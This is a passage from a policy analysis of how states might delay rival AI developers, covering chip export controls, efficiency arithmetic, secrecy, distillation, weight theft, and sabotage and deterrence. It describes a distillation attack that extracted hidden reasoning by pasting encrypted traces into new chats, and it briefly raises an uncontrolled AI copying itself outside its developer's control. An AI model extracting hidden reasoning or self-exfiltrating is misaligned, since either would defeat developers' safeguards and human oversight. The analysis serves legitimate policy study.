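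These sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can check their forecasts. But The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones within a week of the rule taking effect. This suggests that the operators expect to lose business.

### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also several times as powerful. Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

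The equipment controls explain much of this. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC can fit only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC will fit in Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuitry instead, but the first Ascend chip built that way is not due until 2030.

SMIC's older process does not greatly limit the number of chips it can make. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that Huawei could make millions of processors a month from at most 20,000 wafers. High-bandwidth memory is the tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips rely on foreign memory that the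 company stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile will run out this year. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory, which suits one stage of inference better than training.

Domestic memory may be even scarcer than that estimate implies. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for about 240,000 chips in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing this memory in volume yet, and that Huawei had not named the source of the memory it ships. In September, Huawei brought the training version of its next chip forward by nine months, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) noted that it also admitted it could not meet demand.

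China's annual output of 880,000 H100-equivalents is small compared with Nvidia's, and Chinese companies cannot match American spending on training and on serving customers. But that output is nearly nine times the size of a 100,000-chip training run, and Beijing could direct much of it to a single developer.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a developer has one kth of the compute that it needs to reach some level of capability with today's methods. If its methods become g times more efficient each year, it will reach that level after

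t = ln k / ln g

years. A developer with a tenth of the compute has to wait until algorithms are ten times more efficient. At the threefold to sixtyfold yearly rates that Barnett cites, this takes between 2.1 and 0.6 years. The table also shows a developer with a 25th of the compute, which is about the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's in 2026, and one with a hundredth, which is Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese memory.

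| Compute available | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency grows tenfold yearly | Efficiency grows sixtyfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 1/25 | 2.9 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 1/100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |

Making the shortage ten times worse adds only another 2.1 years of delay at the slow rate, because efficiency gains compound. To delay a rival by ten years at that rate, a government would have to limit it to 1/59,000 of the compute it needs, which is a single chip even for a very large training run. At the faster rates, a government could not achieve a ten-year delay.

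The calculation assumes that the denied developer benefits fully from algorithmic progress, either by using published methods or by finding equally good ones itself. If its efficiency only doubled each year, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need 3.3 years instead of 2.1. But a shortage of chips could also make efficiency improve faster by giving engineers more reason to economise. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

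It also assumes that the developer's compute stays fixed. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the developer's stock grew that fast, the developer would need only 1.1 years at the slow rate. A government that wants the full delay has to stop the developer's stock from growing, which means blocking smuggling, rental and domestic production together.

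We can roughly check the formula against the measured gap between the United States and China. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, based on Epoch AI's estimates of their shares of world shipments (72% and 10%). The formula implies that China should be 1.8 years behind if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and about six months behind if it grows sixtyfold. The measured gap in 2026 is four to eight months. Either algorithms are improving near the top of that range, or Chinese developers are getting help that the formula leaves out, such as rented chips and distillation. The check is rough because national totals are a poor guide to the compute behind any one model, but it does not support hopes of a long delay.

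### Whether the controls work or backfire

Supporters of the controls can reasonably say that the controls have not been properly tested in the past four years. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Chinese developers could rent the best American chips until last month. The stockpiles are running out just as the new rule closes the rental market, so the shortage may only now be becoming serious. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both the chip rule and the limits on distillation as attacks on tactics that Chinese developers have long relied on.

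They can also point out that the shortage compounds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes generous assumptions about Huawei, including that it will produce four million chips in 2027. Even so, Huawei's computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If American compute grew 2.5 times a year while China's stood still, a tenfold advantage would become more than sixtyfold in two years. Each year, China's lag would grow by about ten months if efficiency triples yearly, and by under three months if efficiency improves sixtyfold yearly.

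This is a good reason to expect the American lead to grow, but the lead can grow while other countries keep making progress. If the United States also halted its own development, the lead would stop growing.

Triolo argues that the controls do more harm than good. They gave Huawei a reason to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, and he expects the pressure on Chinese developers to ease as domestic supply grows. He estimates that the controls cost American and allied chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, which leaves them less to spend on research. China retaliated by restricting critical minerals and rare earths. Triolo also fears that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it thought American companies were about to reach human-level AI with Taiwanese chips. He argues that the controls have also blocked any international regime for AI safety, because it would need China's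 cooperation.

Huawei's sales fit the claim about substitutes. *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware) puts the company's 2025 revenue from these chips at $7.5 billion, so it expects growth of 60%. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that geopolitics and the drive for self-reliance were speeding Nvidia's retreat. But Huawei is taking over the Chinese market without replacing all the compute that China has lost. Its customers get far less than Nvidia could have sold them, and the shortfall is growing. China also began subsidising its chip industry years before the controls, with a large state fund in 2014, so the controls cannot be the only reason for its effort.

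The backfire argument is therefore weak for the rest of this decade and stronger afterwards. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, and nobody can predict with much confidence what China will be able to make in 2035. A government that wants a halt lasting decades has to account for that uncertainty, which a government seeking two years for safety research can mostly ignore.

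### The precedent of CoCom

The United States and its allies ran a much longer embargo during the Cold War. They founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, in 1949 to keep weapons and advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Without a treaty, members agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, and each enforced them under its own laws. The committee lasted until 1994.

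Soviet computing stayed years behind American computing throughout this period. From the late 1960s, Soviet engineers built their main line of computers by copying IBM's System/360, which tied them to designs that IBM was already replacing. The CoCom embargo probably contributed to the lag, but central planning did too, and historians cannot easily separate the effects. The embargo did not stop the Soviet Union from building intercontinental missiles and nuclear submarines, the weapons its opponents feared most.

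CoCom's failures came from its own members. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Siberian gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts, and Washington gave up within months. The United States now claims similar authority over foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which also depends on allies tolerating it.

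Today's controls lack CoCom's formal consultation, since the United States writes most of the rules alone and presses its allies to follow them. China is a far larger trading partner for those allies than the Soviet Union was, so they lose more trade by complying. But no Soviet supplier depended on a single foreign manufacturer as completely as Nvidia's customers depend on TSMC.

### Whom denial can reach, and for how long

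Withholding chips can work against many rivals at once. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. No third country has a chip industry like China's to fall back on, so a shortage would hit most other developers harder and for longer than Chinese ones.

The exceptions are developers in the chip-making countries and in other allied states. If a bloc withheld chips from its own members, it would turn them into opponents while still needing their factories. The United States has already given its allies some reason to worry. In June 2026 it required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, including businesses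 and government users in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski advise these countries to negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool their resources to build regional capability.

On the evidence so far, withholding chips and chip-making tools delays rival developers but does not prevent them from reaching a given level of capability. A well-enforced embargo might delay China by between several months and about four years, depending mainly on how fast algorithms improve. That could cover a short pause or the time it takes to negotiate, but a ten-year halt would need 9.5 years of delay. Tighter hardware controls would not add much, because a few years of better algorithms would make up for even a hundredfold shortage of hardware. Slowing the spread of those algorithms to China would lengthen the delay far more.

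## Keeping methods and models from spreading

The estimate that a chip shortage delays a rival by up to about four years assumes that the rival benefits from everyone's discoveries, so its efficiency at least triples each year. If a leader could cut the rival off from those discoveries, the rival would have only its own research, and the same formula would give much longer delays.

| Rival's yearly efficiency gain | With 1/10 of the compute it needs | With 1/25 | With 1/100 |
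|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 7.9 years | 11.4 years |
| 1.2 times | 12.6 years | 17.7 years | 25.3 years |

To hold back a rival with a 25th of its compute for ten years, the leader would have to keep the rival's efficiency gains below 38% a year. Chinese developers could probably exceed that rate on their own, because they invent methods as well as copy them. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm behind its R1 model in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed the model that R1 later matched. But incomplete secrecy could still help considerably, because slowing a rival's gains from threefold to twofold a year would add 1.7 years to the delay.

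### Papers, people and spies

American companies already publish much less than they did. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method. But universities and Chinese companies still publish, and many methods take little computing capacity to develop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

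The other half would be easier to keep from a rival that lacks chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of some of the most important methods depends on the scale of training. A rival might read about such a method but be unable to test it properly.

A government could require researchers to submit papers for review before publication. This would slow its own researchers, who learn from the same papers, and American courts might strike it down as a restraint on free speech.

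Staff take methods with them when they change jobs, and California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A government could require security clearances or keep foreigners out of sensitive work, but many of the best researchers in American laboratories come from China, and excluding them could lead them to work there instead. The United States made that mistake with Qian Xuesen, a founder of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Officials suspected him of communism, took away his clearance in 1950 and let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the missile programme.

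Spies and thieves can also steal a developer's methods and models. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with Chinese companies. A developer can limit such losses by letting each employee see only part of the work. But researchers who cannot see one another's results repeat experiments and miss mistakes, which slows the developer's own work.

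### How quickly others reproduced o1

OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. Unlike earlier models, o1 worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. But it said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. Other developers soon released reasoning models.

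| Date | Developer and model | Weeks after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, R1-Lite-Preview | 10 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba, QwQ-32B-Preview | 11 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek, R1 | 19 |

DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics competition and that o1 scored 79.2%. It also published R1's weights and training method. DeepSeek gave an ordinary model mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers. This raised the model's competition score from 15.6% to 71.0% in an experiment that used no worked examples. Less than two weeks later, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere described using 1,000 examples generated by Google's model to teach an open model to reason. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s.

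Part of this was independent discovery, since DeepSeek already had its algorithm. But the announcement probably helped a lot. The press reported on an OpenAI project called Q\* in November 2023, and Reuters later identified it as an early stage of the work that led to o1. If so, OpenAI kept the method to itself for at least ten months, and DeepSeek matched the result about four months after seeing it. A rival that knows an approach works can use its scarce chips on that approach instead of many others. A developer can withhold that news only by keeping the model secret, which means giving up the revenue from selling it and leaving the public unaware of what it can do.

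### Distillation and the disputes of 2026

A developer that distils a model sends it thousands or millions of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes an early example from November 2024, when researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers and translating them to make 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers with few chips because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times.

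Distillation does not replace the rest of training. American agencies estimate that Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens, or word fragments, from American models, while a frontier model trains on trillions. A company still needs the chips to build a capable model before it can train that model to imitate a better one.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies bought it from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts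 at once.

In July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers objected that he had offered no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026).

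In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the accusation in a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Part of the agencies' case against DeepSeek cannot be right as written. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington used the accusations to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

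OpenAI described another campaign at the end of that month. Users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation, pasted it into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July and had found 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the campaign down. It blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but published no evidence.

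Large-scale distillation is well documented, since Anthropic traced accounts through payment methods and technical records. How much Chinese developers gained from it is much less clear. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese developers were catching up, while two people familiar with those developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. American companies have a stake in the issue because they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also cites distillation as a reason for stricter chip controls.

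By mid-October, the US government had not put any Chinese company on its trade blacklist for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Developers have done more. Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning, and it estimated that its new methods had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests, an attacker's success rate at extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

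Such large reductions could still leave a rival with plenty of training data. A 99% cut in the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would leave 160,000, which is more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and over thirty times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers used. But hiding the reasoning also makes each exchange less useful for training. OpenAI found that models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it.

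One source partly blamed these defences for the delay to Zhipu's model, which is the first sign that they are hurting Chinese developers. If the defences hold, the gap between Chinese and American models in 2027 should indicate how much Chinese developers had relied on distillation, although the effect of the defences will be hard to separate from that of the new chip rule.

Hiding a model's reasoning hurts some customers. O'Shei argues that people who run AI agents need to read the reasoning, because it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. A developer could stop distillation of its models by selling no access to them, but it would lose its business.

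### Weights that anyone can copy

Copying a model's weights gives a rival the finished product. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive or to send over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in just over two hours. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. Someone posted them on a public forum about a week later.

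A developer can slow theft over a network by capping how much data leaves its computers. Suppose a data centre sends customers a billion words a day, which is about six gigabytes of text. If the operator allowed twice that much traffic, a thief using all the spare capacity would need more than five months to copy out a terabyte of model weights. Compressing the weights tenfold would cut this to 17 days. The cap also hinders engineers, who need to move weights between data centres, and it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

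Nobody needs to steal a model whose weights have been openly released. The American government could forbid its own companies to release weights, but the best open models are Chinese, so a ban would mainly hurt the researchers and businesses that use American ones. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. British and American testers reported on 23 July that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse.

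Deleting a model before anyone releases it would not reassure other governments either. Training puts copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save intermediate versions throughout. Even with tamper-proof records of the whole process, someone could reconstruct the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use. The developer has the best opportunity to do this, so other states would have little reason to trust its claim that the model is gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

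Plutonium is easier to track than model weights. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how much plutonium a reactor has produced and look for any that is missing, but copying weights uses nothing up, so there is no total to check. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other governments have to police inference, which is much harder than policing training. This is a strong reason to aim controls at training.

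### Export controls on models, and the encryption precedent

Governments have begun to control models themselves. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a licensing order that covered even foreigners living in the United States. The order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide until 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski connect the order to reports that one of Anthropic's models could find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

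The order showed that the US government can block access to a model within days, which would also stop anyone from distilling it. But for nineteen days it cut off American customers and allies as well as rivals, and it didn't affect what other developers already knew. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 fifteen days after the models became available again.

China's commerce ministry proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The ministry would simplify licensing for open-source exports. It would also exempt technology that open-source releases or papers have already made public, in effect acknowledging that a state cannot take such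 technology back. If Chinese companies keep publishing their best work, the exemption will cover more technology with each release.

The United States has tried to contain software before. In the early 1990s, it classed strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can recover it, as a munition. Companies could generally export only products with short, 40-bit keys. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away a much stronger program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for about three years without bringing charges. Because the rules did not cover printed books, supporters published the program's code on paper, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version back into a computer.

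By then the encryption that the United States allowed companies to export gave almost no protection. A French researcher had broken a 40-bit key in eight days in 1995, using the idle time of about 120 computers. A 1999 survey by George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The United States dropped most of the controls in January 2000, but some websites still accepted the weak export version in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force a connection to use it.

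Like AI, encryption software could be copied for free and written by foreigners, and its underlying mathematics was already public. But it needed no special equipment, since PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. A stolen AI training method is of limited use to someone who cannot get tens of thousands of chips, so controls on methods and hardware reinforce each other. The comparison with encryption fits a finished model much better, because running one takes few chips.

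Commercial interests also differ. American software companies lobbied against the encryption controls because they were losing foreign sales, whereas AI companies want to keep their methods secret. But AI companies also want to sell access to their models around the world, and that access makes distillation possible.

### Whether secrecy gets easier when AI does the research

All these leaks happened while people were doing the research and selling the results. Some who expect an intelligence explosion think secrecy will become much easier. Once AI systems do the research, they expect few or no humans to understand the important details, which would leave rivals almost nobody to recruit or bribe. They also expect copying to be too slow to matter. If the leader's research runs a hundred times faster than today's, then in the six months a rival needs to reverse-engineer a new product, the leader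 will make as much progress as would take fifty years at today's pace.

This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the rival copies at human speed. A rival with its own capable AI could copy faster, and it would also have the leader's products as clues. How much its AI would help depends on how far its systems are behind the leader's. Systems six months behind might be close to useless in a very fast intelligence explosion but fairly effective in a slower one.

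Automating AI research also creates something new to steal. Today, a rival that wanted a leading developer's expertise would have to hire hundreds of people. If the expertise were in a model's weights, the rival could get it all in one theft and run as many copies as it had chips for. Scher notes that AI researchers are far easier to copy than human ones and considerably harder to detect. A system that its developer did not fully control might even copy itself to computers outside the developer's control.

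Automated researchers would therefore improve secrecy most for a leader that was far ahead, protected its weights well and sold none of its best systems. Such a leader would rely on its lead as much as on secrecy. A government that wanted a halt could not use this method, because it would first have to build the automated researchers that the halt was meant to prevent.

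## Sabotage, military force and deterrence

A state could use a cyberattack or missiles to damage a data centre that a rival has already built and filled with chips, when it is too late for export controls or secrecy to help. A state that alone had this power could in principle stop all the others. If several states had it, each might hold back for fear of what the others would do, even without a treaty.

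### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the great powers are already in this position. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which any nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply.

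A state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it alone controlled the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals who expect either outcome have good reason to wreck the project before it finishes. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this would be fairly easy, so a government should expect a bid for dominance to fail and should not attempt one.

They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder that starts with espionage. The next steps are covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade a training run, then open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, then missile strikes on either, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They doubt that missiles would be necessary but see no good defence against them. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several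 hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could use the extra years to interfere.

This kind of deterrence has to be maintained. Each side needs to know what steps the other would take to escalate, or it may mistake sabotage for the start of a war. Data centres should be far from cities. Governments need some way to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service, which might mean inspections by AI systems that report only whether a site is obeying the rules. Chips must be kept from terrorists and reckless regimes, because threats deter only those who weigh consequences. Neither side should fortify its data centres, following the model of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

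Proponents of this standoff see it as temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, hope it would delay destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to something easier to verify.

### Red lines and hidden projects

Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger because a government can see missiles coming and knows who launched them, as Wildeford and Delaney (2025) point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. AI instead improves a little with each release, and no single release obviously justifies an attack.

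Hendrycks has proposed drawing a definite line at the point where thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. He and his co-authors call this an intelligence recursion, and it could set off an intelligence explosion. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line leaves almost no time to respond. AI systems take over research gradually, so a foreign spy would have to notice when people stopped mattering to the work. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can gain abilities after training when somebody gives it better tools.

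Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. The example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a government may not know whether anything has happened in a rival's AI research.

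Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an activity it cannot see until the inspections begin. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values, but with a greater risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja would use early, limited sabotage as a warning. But a developer who mistakes covert sabotage for a technical fault will not be warned, and this mistake is likely because training runs often go wrong.

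A rival might also hide its project. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground sites and training spread over many locations. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to conceal easily. That is true for now, but better algorithms will let later projects reach the same capability in smaller buildings. Some of the computers are also in third countries. If the White House is right that the Chinese company Moonshot used chips in Thailand, bombing that hardware would mean bombing Thailand.

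### Damage that only delays

A rival can recover from a successful attack. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and watch its performance closely, so Abecassis expects a team that discovered tampering to return to the last good copy. Missiles would do more lasting harm, but owners can replace chips and buildings. In the tabletop exercises he describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he never saw either stop, though he admits the sample is small.

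If sabotage only returns a state to where it would have been anyway, the threat of it may not deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, observe that halting a programme costs a state about as much as losing the programme to an attack. A government might then reason that it has little to lose by trying. Suppose that winning is worth V to it, that trying costs C more than holding back, and that sabotage stops the attempt with probability q. Trying pays if

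(1 − q)V > C

If winning is worth a hundred times the extra cost, sabotage has to succeed at least 99% of the time to deter the attempt. The extra cost could be small for a country whose companies are building the data centres anyway. But a government that took the danger of losing control seriously would value winning much less, so less reliable sabotage might be enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some government might race despite threats of sabotage. They argue that the threats would still make it spend money on protection and might steer it towards less dangerous methods. If it fortified its projects and refused to negotiate, other states would know what it intended. These are real benefits, but they would only delay the government and inform other states, not stop it.

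Repeated attacks also get harder, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. Suppose each strike sets a project back two years. Even if algorithmic efficiency only triples each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips at the first strike needs about 15 at the fifth. A state enforcing a ten-year halt this way would eventually have to search a whole country for a couple of servers.

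### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The best historical evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, which are also expensive, technically difficult and dependent on large sites.

| Attack | Aim | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli air raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Keep Iraq from making plutonium for a bomb | Disputed, from none to several years | Started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium |
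| Stuxnet computer worm, Iran, 2009 to 2010 | Slow uranium enrichment without an open attack | From almost none to about two years | Replaced the broken machines and added thousands more |
| Israeli and American air strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Destroy the enrichment programme | From a few months to two years | Shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| American and Israeli air strikes on Iran from February 2026 | Prevent Iran from building a bomb | Substantial, with no agreed figure | Continued to keep inspectors out |

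Supporters of preventive attack often cite Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, since Iraq never got a bomb. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have monitored it. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued from Iraqi sources that the raid turned a hesitant weapons effort into a determined one. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft missed much of the secret programme because their planners did not know where it was. United Nations inspectors found and dismantled it afterwards. Syria is a better example of success, because Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007 and Syria never rebuilt it.

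The Stuxnet worm, which most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Abecassis writes that it probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. By 2013, Iran had roughly twice as many centrifuges as before the attack. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of them and sent nearly all of its enriched uranium abroad. The agreement limited Iran's enrichment program more than the worm had, although the United States abandoned it three years later.

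Before the strikes of June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iran's enrichment plants. American and Israeli intelligence did not suggest that Iran had recently moved towards building a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes*. Estimates of the damage varied. President Trump said the bombing had "totally obliterated" three main facilities. Fortune (2025) reported that the Pentagon's intelligence agency thought they were badly damaged but not destroyed, and that the delay to Iran's programme might be only a few months. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called that estimate preliminary and low-confidence. The Pentagon later spoke of a delay of up to two years. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) notes that the head of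 the IAEA also expected a delay of months. Satellite images in *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, showed significant damage and the first efforts to rebuild.

Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors into nearly all the sites that had not been bombed, but not into the bombed ones. PBS reported that the agency estimated Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade and potentially enough for ten bombs. The agency does not know what has happened to this uranium.

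The war that began on 28 February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear sites. In May, the Institute for Science and International Security, another Washington think tank, found that the attacks had crippled Iran's work on nuclear weapons and killed people central to it (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). One of the institute's researchers said in Arab News' *Iran nuclear program 'set back' but not wiped out* that rebuilding would take significant time and money, but that the gains from the attacks were not permanent. Reuters (2026) reported that after three months of war the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of the programme. This is weak evidence that the attacks failed, because inspectors could not visit the sites.

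The Iranian case is much stronger evidence of another drawback of using force. The attackers destroyed plants and killed experts, but they also lost the inspections that had been their best source of information about what remained. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year and has never let the agency inspect. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) says that a week after that report, the United States joined Britain, France and Germany in pressing Iran to readmit inspectors.

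In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps analysed cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or considered attacking, another country's nuclear programme. States were more likely to do either if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. In a 2011 companion study on the effects of such attacks, Kreps and Fuhrmann concluded that attacks can delay a programme, but only under limited conditions.

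All three factors apply to the United States' view of China, which it fought in Korea. In the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, American officials discussed attacking its nuclear programme and decided against it.

### Weak rivals and nuclear-armed ones

Unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran, the United States and China, the leading countries in AI, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that either would go to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. It argues that leaders might take the risk if they could see an intelligence explosion under way, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

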